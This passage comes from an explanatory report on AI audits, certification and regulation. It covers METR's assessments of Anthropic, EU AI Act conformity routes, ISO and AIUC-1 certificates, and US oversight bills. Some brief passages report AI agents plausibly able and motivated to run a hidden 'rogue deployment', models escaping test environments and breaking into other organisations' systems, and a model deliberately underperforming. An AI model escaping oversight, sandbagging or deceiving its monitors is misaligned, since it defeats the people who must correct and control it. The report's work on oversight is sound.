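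- **Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.** In March, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 from an unredacted copy, and found that the report generally represented its evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) was more critical of a report on the risks of automating AI research, and concluded that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report cited a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. It also relied heavily on internal tests and monitoring that it only summarised. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.
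- **A report on four companies.** METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its first Frontier Risk Report, for which it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to confidential facts such as how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge. Evaluators who tested only the public products could hardly have reached that conclusion, which supports the argument for looking at the whole company.
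- **An assessment from inside Anthropic.** In the autumn, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

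METR's main estimate in the autumn was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising.

### Has any audit reached the second level?

Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, but as of early December nobody appears to have published an audit under that label. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic comes closest. The evaluators spent months on it, interviewed staff, and saw records of how the company used its computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they worked in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

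But METR set out to measure the pace of research. An AAL-2 auditor would also have to repeat a sample of the company's safety evaluations, attack its safeguards and trace its release decisions. So there is now good evidence that a leading developer will grant roughly this depth of access, but little is known yet about what a full AAL-2 audit would find.

The assessment also tested the central bargain, that the public would get conclusions without the confidential evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

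METR publicly disagreed with the company despite the redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with the same access, agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but added that those models had plausibly already reached the early-warning threshold.

Readers still have to take much on trust. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, and the public could not tell who was right. Brundage and colleagues propose that an oversight body read the unredacted reports and inspect the audits, but only from AAL-3 upwards. The autumn assessment suggests that such a body would already be useful at AAL-2.

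### Objections and replies

Cost is the easiest objection to answer, at least for the largest developers. A million dollars is little to a company such as Anthropic. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Cost matters more if only some companies volunteer, because careful developers then pay for audits while careless competitors do not. Brundage and colleagues therefore want governments to require audits before buying AI for fields such as health and defence, and they expect insurers to add pressure. They would also reserve the expensive levels of auditing for the greatest risks.

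Companies worry more about leaks. An auditor who sees model weights or training methods could expose them to thieves, and one who works for several developers could carry ideas from one to another. The proposed safeguards come mostly from other industries. Auditors can work on site with monitored laptops, and different auditors can see different parts of the most sensitive material. In company takeovers, "clean teams" read a rival's secrets but stay out of decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have also tried software that lets an evaluator test a model while each side keeps its secrets, but only on small models that were not in commercial use. These measures protect the company during the audit, but the two sides must still agree on how much the auditor may publish afterwards, and the METR case suggests that this may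 be harder to negotiate.

The shortage of qualified people looks more serious. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician quoted by Krywko, says he has audited around 30 AI companies and argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. METR's team at Anthropic was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to Anthropic, and that the company could revoke any authority METR has there.

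Brundage and colleagues propose easing the shortage by letting a lead auditor assemble specialists from several organisations, and by training academics who already have many of the technical skills. Many of the best-qualified people own shares in the companies. They could contribute as specialists if they disclosed their holdings, but could not lead the audit. These measures would enlarge the pool, though probably not fast enough for several companies to have AAL-2 audits at once.

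Chiodo also thinks that auditors need access to people more than to documents, because an auditor with a million files and nobody to ask can't get anything done. The proposal therefore includes interviews with staff at every level. But working among a company's staff could make auditors reluctant to criticise them, which is part of the wider problem of keeping auditors independent.

The remaining objection is that auditors have little to audit against. Existing laws mostly require a frontier developer to have a safety policy, with few requirements for its contents. Companies' own claims are often too vague to check. Brundage and colleagues suggest fixing general goals and letting the detailed methods change with the technology, as the US overseer of financial auditors does. A group of evaluators has published a first standard, AEF-1, which covers matters such as independence, access and disclosure.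 Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" in *The Launch of AVERI*. In September 2026, Anthropic said there were still no standards for what evaluators working inside a company should see or how they should report.

This objection is largely valid. METR's criticism in May shows that an auditor can find weak reasoning even without an agreed standard. But if nobody has decided how much risk is acceptable, two competent auditors could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a company is safe enough. Brundage and colleagues mention proposals for governments to set such limits but do not choose among them.

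AVERI hopes to develop a more demanding standard. It plans some pilot audits but does not intend to become a regular auditor. When AVERI launched, The Decoder reported that it had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million. Brundage lists its funders as Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving, Geoff Ralston, Craig Falls, the Good Forever Foundation, the AI Underwriting Company, Sympatico Ventures, and several non-executive employees and former employees of frontier AI companies. No donor provides most of the money. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have also offered free use of their models. Staff at Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company are also among the proposal's co-authors. An underwriter would plausibly benefit from more auditing, since audits would supply the data that insurers need to price AI risks.

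## The case for certification against published standards

Auditors with the same evidence can still disagree about whether a system is good enough if nobody has set the criteria. Supporters of certification want experts to write and publish the criteria first, so that certifiers can check every product or company against the same standard.

### What a certificate offers a buyer

Suppose the head of personnel at a furniture maker with 60 employees is choosing between three vendors of CV-screening software. One sends her a forty-page audit report, another sends a shorter report from an auditor who tested different things, and the third sends a brochure. She has no sensible way to compare them. If there were a published standard for hiring software, she could ask each vendor for its certificate and make a shortlist without reading a report.

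In a commissioned audit, the company and the auditor decide what to test, and a company that expects trouble with Polish applications can leave them out. A good standard sets the same minimum tests for every company. Vendors know before they build a product what they will have to show, and critics who find the criteria too weak can say so in public. Certification should also cost less per product, because experts design the tests once for the whole market. A small vendor could hardly afford even the lowest level of audit that Brundage and colleagues propose.

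Buyers also need a reason to trust the certifier, which accreditation is meant to provide. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes the risk of leaving it out, using an accord that several large AI companies signed with the White House in September 2026. The companies committed to bringing in outside auditors or evaluators, but the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai wants minimum qualifications, defined criteria, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of the assessors' work. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from such rules, but without them buyers would have trouble comparing results whichever firm did the assessments.

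Accreditation has limits, as the failures of officially recognised assessors of medical devices show. A certificate is also only as good as its criteria, and most of the criteria for AI have not been written yet. The European Union has gone furthest in trying to write them.

### How the EU AI Act uses standards

The AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, on matters such as data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The requirements are general, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write the technical detail at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows such a "harmonised standard", authorities presume that it has met the legal requirements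 the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity.

Readers of news coverage could easily think that every high-risk system needs an outside assessor. The law does not require that.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics: remote identification, sorting people into categories, emotion recognition | A notified body, though the provider may assess itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | 2 December 2027 |
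| The seven other listed areas, including employment, education, migration and essential services | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that is a safety component of a regulated product such as a medical device, or is itself such a product | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, which may be a notified body or the manufacturer | 2 August 2028 |

According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers in the seven areas outside biometrics follow a procedure called internal control, which does not involve a notified body. The Commission may extend outside assessment to these areas after considering how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

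For biometrics, a notified body examines the AI system's technical documentation and the provider's quality management system (its procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products). It then monitors the quality management system, as the European Commission's *Annex VII* page explains. The provider can choose any notified body, unless the customer is an EU institution or a police, immigration or asylum authority, in which case a public market surveillance authority takes that role. A provider can do the assessment itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are substitute rules the Commission can issue. No harmonised standard yet covers the technical requirements, so a provider of face-recognition software would probably need a notified body if the rules applied today.

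The European Union rewrote the procedure for regulated products in July 2026. The maker of an AI-based diagnostic device follows the usual procedure for medical devices, and whoever carries it out must also check the AI requirements and the quality management system. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it has followed the harmonised standards for the product. The manufacturer keeps that option only if it has also followed harmonised standards or common specifications for all the AI requirements. Adding a high-risk AI component does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to hire a notified body.

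Lawmakers also took machinery out of this arrangement. Machinery law will cover AI in industrial machines, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements to that law by August 2028.

The EU AI Act, Europe's main law on AI standards, relies heavily on internal control, in which companies assess their own compliance. This isn't certification as the term is normally defined, because no third party takes part. The Act is therefore limited as evidence that certification works for AI.

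### The CV-screening system's route

The CV company has to assess itself because employment is one of the listed areas. The obligations apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the procedure, which is short. The company verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act. It examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements. It then verifies that its design and development process and its plans for monitoring the system after release match the documentation. After these checks, it signs a declaration of conformity, registers the system in an EU database and applies the CE mark, which is also used on toys and kettles.

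The developer of the language model holds some of the facts that a provider needs. Under the July amendments, a provider and its model supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply, and authorities can fine a company that breaks this rule. Small and medium-sized companies may fill in a simplified documentation form.

The furniture maker's head of personnel would then see a CE mark on the product. The mark would mean that the vendor declares the system compliant, even if no outsider had tested it with a single CV. A buyer can tell when a notified body has taken part in an assessment because its identification number follows the mark, but few buyers of office software are likely to know this.

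If the company puts the system on the market before these obligations take effect in December 2027, they will apply only once it significantly changes the design. Replacing the language model might count as such a change, but rewording an instruction probably would not. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A job applicant in 2028 could therefore still face an older system that nobody, including its maker, has assessed under the Act.

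### Late standards and missing assessors

The rules for listed systems were due to apply in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them, largely because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then an extended one. The Parliament gives the extended deadline as August 2025, while a presentation published by the Council of the EU gives it as August 2026, but the full set was not ready by either date.

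CEN and CENELEC adopted an exceptional fast track for standards in October 2025. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they can skip the formal vote on a standard if the public enquiry goes well. They leave any comments from the enquiry for the next version.

The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert records that it became a harmonised standard on 14 October. It covers the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI, according to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). By following it, the CV company could show that it has the procedures the Act requires, but it would not learn how accurate the ranking must be or how large a gap between men and women is too large.

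As of October 2026, the other harmonised standards were still in development. The joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC has published 18 standards and is developing 35 more, according to Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, but the published ones include technical reports and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists. The Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose models, which include the frontier models discussed earlier. Developers of these models can follow a code of practice instead, but doing so gives them no presumption of conformity.

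Notified bodies are also late. In May 2026, Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned that countries could not begin designating AI assessors until the necessary implementing acts were in place, perhaps in early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the assessors and assess the devices.

The July amendments should help somewhat. A body that already assesses products under laws such as those on medical devices can also assess the AI in them, if an authority has checked that it meets some of the Act's requirements for notified bodies. It must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028, and where the product law allows, it can use a single application for both laws. However, the preamble describes this interim power as lasting 18 months from July 2026, so it would run out about six months before the product rules take effect. The operative article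 mentions only the application deadline. It is unclear what a body that applied on time may do if it is still waiting for an answer in the spring of 2028.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certifiers

Companies that want a certificate now can get one under ISO/IEC 42001, an AI management standard published in 2023. Standard Intelligence, a compliance vendor, recommends using it and other international standards until the European ones arrive. Unlike EN 18286, ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

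An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the company's management system. To get one, the CV company would have to set objectives for its use of AI, assess the risks and the effects on people, choose controls for them, audit itself, and correct the problems it finds. The certifier reads the policies, interviews staff and samples the records. It might pick the March and June updates and ask to see the risk assessment for each.

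The certifier checks whether the company has a sound way of setting and pursuing its objectives, and would not normally submit thousands of paired CVs. The company has a good deal of freedom in choosing those objectives, so two vendors could hold the same certificate even if one tolerates a gap of one percentage point between men and women and the other a gap of five. The company also proposes which parts of its business the certificate will cover, so a buyer should check that they include the product on offer.

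ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. Certifiers must show that their audit teams understand both AI and management systems, and must allow enough auditor time for the client's size and complexity. ISO/IEC 17021-1 already requires certifiers to be impartial and forbids them from acting as consultants on the management systems they certify. Accreditors such as UKAS can use these requirements to decide which certifiers to recognise.

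This addresses part of Desai's complaint by setting out who is competent to judge an AI management system, but judging whether a model is safe takes different skills.

### A certificate that includes testing

AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents, which are systems that use tools and carry out several steps on their own. It comes from the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), one of AVERI's funders. Certification involves technical tests of the agent itself, repeated every quarter.

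In 2026, AIUC and the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants, announced they would offer AIUC-1 certification together with SOC 2 examinations. In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant reports on a service company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. Business customers often ask for these reports before they trust a supplier with data. Desai calls the pairing a promising step, because accountants know how to examine controls and evidence while technical testers know how models fail. She adds that even a good method cannot produce credible results if the people applying it lack expertise or independence.

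The SOC 2 examination and the agent test cover different risks for a buyer. Suppose the CV company let its system write to applicants for missing documents and book interviews. The SOC 2 examination could show that only authorised staff can open the stored CVs. An agent test could check whether the system can be tricked into revealing one applicant's details to another, or whether hidden text in a CV can make it book an interview.

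Quarterly testing is clearly better than a certificate that stands for years without a new test. But if an agent is updated monthly, tests in January and April would miss the February and March versions. It would help to know how often certified agents fail a later test. If almost none do, either the agents are very stable or the tests are too easy, and outsiders would need the test results to tell which.

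### What a certificate of process leaves out

Unlike AIUC-1, EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 are both about how a company organises its work, so Michael Power's complaint about auditors who check the controls instead of the work applies to them almost exactly. A well-organised company can still ship a system that marks down women who took maternity leave.

One reply is that tests of the finished product miss things too. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, point out that an attacker can tamper with training data in ways that nobody can detect in the finished model. They compare AI with medicines and nuclear power, where overseers examine the whole design process because the final product alone doesn't show whether it is safe.

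The results of a product test may not hold after the next update, but a good procedure for checking each release gives buyers at least some reason to expect the new version to be sound too.

Both replies are right, but they justify a more thorough examination than a management-system certificate usually involves. Manheim and colleagues want auditors to look at how the developer collected its data, test partly trained versions of a model, and survey employees about the risks they see. They also want auditors to ask for records of safety failures that the company caught itself. A responsible company should have some, so they would treat having none as a warning sign. The same test applies to the CV company's signed fairness reviews. If no review in two years has delayed a release, the certifier should find out whether the reviewers were really looking for problems.

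A certifier could do this within the existing framework by repeating the company's fairness test on one past update. If the result differed from the one on file, the procedure would be failing, even if the paperwork were complete. The company would have to keep old versions and test data for the certifier to repeat the test.

### Standards that fall behind

Manheim and colleagues think fixed standards can do harm, because they go out of date and multiply until nobody knows which to follow. Their example is ChatGPT. In less than a year, its underlying model changed from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and it gained the ability to interpret and then create images. A safety standard written for the original product would have covered little of the later version.

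A model can also become riskier when other people build something around it. In early 2023, a program called AutoGPT linked several instances of a language model so they could pursue multi-step plans. Until then, people had assumed that models that only produced text could not do this, and auditors had not tested for it.

The European timetable supports the complaint. The first harmonised standard came almost three and a half years after the Commission's request, and it covers management procedures, which probably change more slowly than the technology.

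Publishing the criteria is certification's great attraction, but it also has drawbacks. Developers who know what is in a test can train a model to pass it, or the questions can leak into the training data by accident. Fixed limits can also discourage further improvement. If a standard allowed a five-point gap between men and women, a vendor for whom fairness is expensive would have a reason to stop improving once the gap fell to 4.9 points.

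The leak is the easier of the two problems to fix. The standard can state publicly that the auditor will compare matched CVs and how she will calculate the gap, while certifiers keep the actual CVs secret and replace them regularly. To address the problem with fixed limits, the certificate could give the measured gap as well as the pass, so that a vendor with a gap of one point can show buyers that result. Buyers would then have to read one number, which still seems reasonable.

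Writing standards faster is hard because much of the delay comes from consulting people. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has questioned the Commission about how transparent and inclusive its AI standard-setting is, and in November 2026 she asked it to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The CEN and CENELEC committee has a special task group on inclusiveness, but the fast track delays dealing with objections from the public enquiry until after publication. Manheim and colleagues say that people harmed by algorithms are rarely represented when experts write standards. For CV screening, those people would include rejected applicants, who have no trade association to represent them at the meetings.

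### A standing board for audit standards

Manheim and colleagues propose an AI Audit Standards Board, a permanent body that would keep revising the standards for auditing AI. Their main model is the US Financial Accounting Standards Board, which issues guidance whenever a new accounting problem comes up. They also cite the US workplace-safety regulator, which writes letters explaining how its rules apply to new cases.

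The board would develop separate requirements for AI systems in general, for the governance of the companies that make them, and for particular uses. Checks should be strictest for an AI model that designs dental implants, lighter for one that designs car parts, and lightest for one that makes objects for online games. For the CV company, an auditor might combine the general requirements with a set written for hiring. If she didn't know how to treat a system that had begun to book interviews, she could ask the board instead of waiting years for a new standard.

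Manheim and colleagues would base the standards mainly on principles, with detailed rules that the board could change. A principle might require the company to disclose how it tested for bias, while a rule might prescribe the paired-CV test. They cite accounting research in which principles led to better auditing than rules did. Principles also leave a company free to use a better test when somebody invents one.

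Certificates based on principles are harder to compare, because two auditors may apply the same principle differently. The head of personnel then has to go back to reading reports. If the board revises its rules often, a certificate from March and one from October may not mean the same thing, though certifiers could print the version of the standard on each certificate. For the core tests in a field such as hiring, fixed rules still seem better, because buyers need to compare many similar products.

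Under the proposal, auditors would also report serious faults even when the company had already fixed them. Manheim and colleagues argue that a company has already failed to build a safe system if it submits an unsafe one and expects the auditor to find the problems. By contrast, certification schemes usually let a client correct a fault and then receive the same certificate as a client that never had it. Publishing the corrected faults would make certificates more informative, although companies might respond by showing auditors less.

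Manheim and colleagues base the proposal on comparisons with other industries and leave much of it open. They want developers, auditors, regulators and international agencies to decide how the board is structured and funded, and whether it should accredit auditors or only publish standards. They accept that a board would not by itself prevent the industry from gaining control of the rules. They also cite the market for digital securities as an example where standard-setters could not keep up.

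In Europe, a board's revisions would give companies no presumption of conformity until the Commission had reviewed them and published a reference in the Official Journal. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard three months later. If the board revised a standard every quarter and each review also took three months, every version would gain legal force at about the time its replacement came out.

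## The case for government examiners, and the case for company responsibility

A certifier can withdraw a certificate and an auditor can publish a damning report, but neither can stop a company from releasing its product. Supporters of government examiners argue that only a public authority can force a developer to give access, block a dangerous release, and answer to voters for how it uses those powers. Opponents reply that developers know their systems best and should control the risks themselves, with public disclosure and hired auditors as a check.

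The argument is mostly about frontier models, and in 2026 much of it took place in the United States. The CV company is involved only as a customer of a large developer. Government testers who check whether a model will help with biological weapons or cyberattacks will not find out whether the screening system marks down women, but they might delay the model the company planned to use in its next update.

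### Why supporters want a public authority

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. That summer, AI systems had escaped their developers' oversight and broken into other organisations' computers. The coalition wanted binding government safety standards and mandatory, independent audits. It argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow.

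A company may know about a safety problem and still not act on it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The executives could also have ignored a hired auditor who repeated those warnings, but a regulator with the power to halt the work would not have needed their agreement.

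Supporters of government examiners often compare AI with medicines. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* cites drug trials as a case where companies are not left to judge their own risks. But drug companies run the trials themselves, under rules from the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides what evidence is good enough and whether the company may sell the drug. A government could likewise leave much of AI testing to developers and keep those two decisions for itself.

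### The EU AI Office

European Union law already gives strong powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. According to METR's *Frontier AI regulations*, the AI Act's safety requirements generally apply to any frontier company that has used at least 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model deployed in the EU.

Under the Act, the AI Office can demand documents from these companies. If the documents are not enough, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can order a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers were due to start in August 2026.

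General-purpose models don't need approval before release in Europe, so the AI Office is closer to an inspector than a gatekeeper. Its inspections will be more useful if it uses its right to deep access. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, described to the Commission a case in which nobody could have detected a model's deliberate underperformance without seeing its internal reasoning.

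### Government testing in Britain and the United States

Government institutes in Britain and the United States test frontier models, but they have relied on developers to cooperate. The British government set up its AI Security Institute as a research body, without a regulator's powers.

The US centre belongs to the Commerce Department. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and most bills and commentary still use that name. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April 2026, the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after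 a few months, and the centre has had no permanent head since. It has also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems perform.

In June, Trump gave officials until 1 August to write a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. A White House official told Semafor that they finished on time. But the White House would not say whether it would publish the framework, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a meeting where officials were to brief them. If the framework stayed private, companies outside that meeting would have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

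Officials have good reason to keep the exact tests secret, but not to hide which models the government reviews, how long a review takes or what happens after a bad result.

It is also unclear how voluntary the reviews are. *Check Before Launch*, from the centrist US think tank Third Way, describes vetting as voluntary but adds that the White House ultimately decides on releases through executive orders and export controls. If so, the White House already controls releases, but without published rules. Third Way wants Congress to replace this with mandatory, transparent vetting.

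### Who would examine, and who could stop a release

Several US proposals rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private examiners that would need a government licence. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a member of Fathom, which developed the idea, compares an IVO's work to a crash test. The IVO would test the product itself, and CAISI, not the company, would set the acceptable level of risk.

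The Great American AI Act, a draft from June 2026, was the first major federal proposal to use IVOs, and it seems to have given them a more modest role. Cybersecurity Dive reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to retain a licensed IVO to audit their compliance with the draft's transparency requirements. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes audits twice a year and a liability shield for the IVOs. If an audit covered only transparency, a developer could pass by publishing an honest account of a dangerous model.

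In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. In July, the draft's sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the part on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that the July version allowed the government to suspend a model's development or deployment. The bill still overrode new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models.

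Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal sponsor, and two rival bills have appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three. The table also includes a draft that Anthropic circulated privately in Congress until Politico published it in October.

| Proposal | Who examines | Who can stop a release | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
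| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | IVOs | The government can block a dangerous model | Stronger state laws survive |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | IVOs | The government must approve an advanced model before release | Stronger state laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Stronger state laws survive |
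| Anthropic's leaked draft | Private evaluators that certify themselves | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it | Overrides state laws on frontier AI |

The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts differ most when the regulator is slow. Under FRONTIER, a developer can release its model unless the government intervenes, so an overworked regulator might miss a dangerous one. Under MONITOR, the developer has to wait for approval. That is safer, but the developer and its customers would press the regulator to approve the model quickly whenever there was a delay.

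The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would require models to meet government safety standards and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. CAISI could limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, quotes her as saying "No industry gets to police itself". Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, makes the milder argument that companies should show they have prepared carefully before powerful systems go into wide use.

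Anthropic's draft would make it much harder to block a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to report it to the Commerce Department. This summer's break-ins probably would not have met the threshold, although they are the sort of warning that a regulator might want to act on.

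According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the Commerce Department would then have to make its own detailed case to a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. The department also could not set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

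Hashim does say the draft has better provisions than the July FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. An Anthropic spokesperson called the draft's policies "sensible". After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the wording on state laws, which its head of federal affairs called "not precise enough".

Requiring a court order has a reasonable purpose, since a White House could use a blocking power to punish a company it dislikes. But a blocking order could take effect at once and lapse unless a judge confirmed it within, say, two weeks. That would protect the company from abuse without making the public wait for a trial.

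### Evaluators inside the company

In most product testing, examiners test what the company considers a finished product. This suits frontier developers poorly because they may use a model internally for months before customers get it. The SAFE AI Act would therefore have government evaluators test models before internal use as well as before public release. An evaluator on site could also hear about a failed test that never made it into a report and ask the engineer who ran it what went wrong.

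Schiff has supported a similar idea. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he called "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and wanted a law to require them everywhere. His MONITOR Act leaves the testing to IVOs.

METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn was voluntary, and the company chose whom to admit and what to redact. Government evaluators with a legal right of access could continue after an unwelcome finding. They would still depend on the company for accounts, computers and introductions, so a law would need to specify what the company must provide. At a minimum, evaluators would need a complete list of models in internal use, a protected place to run tests, and a way to report problems without going through management.

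Government evaluators inside a company would face the same risks as private auditors who work there. Rotating them between companies would keep them from growing too close to the staff, but would make it easier for secrets to reach a competitor.

### The case for company responsibility

Developers have the models, the training records and the people who built the models. They can fix a faulty control the same day, while a regulator must first learn that the control exists. Some of this year's incidents became public because companies disclosed them. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic described four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents.

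This is good evidence that companies can find problems before outsiders do, but weaker evidence that they report all of them. The coalition that wrote to the Senate says companies have not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. Supporters of company responsibility therefore usually accept that some disclosure should be compulsory.

California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, is the main example. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must also publish transparency reports covering intended uses, supported languages and third-party evaluations. The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that state definitions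 of such an incident include a model using deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 lets the public compare what a company promised with what it did, but it doesn't require the company to promise much or to let outsiders check. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by disclosing that fact. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance far beyond the state.

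Other states are moving towards compulsory checks. Illinois legislators passed SB 315, a bill that requires independent audits. In Massachusetts, the Senate voted to require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The measure is part of an economic development bill, and the House version omits it, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). The two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree.

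### The White House accord

The fullest recent statement of company responsibility is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026 by Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord creates no legal duties, although it acknowledges that laws might follow. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

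Its four commitments had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the agreed deadlines.

| Layer | What the accord asks for | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring of models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and safeguards against unintended access to other systems | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
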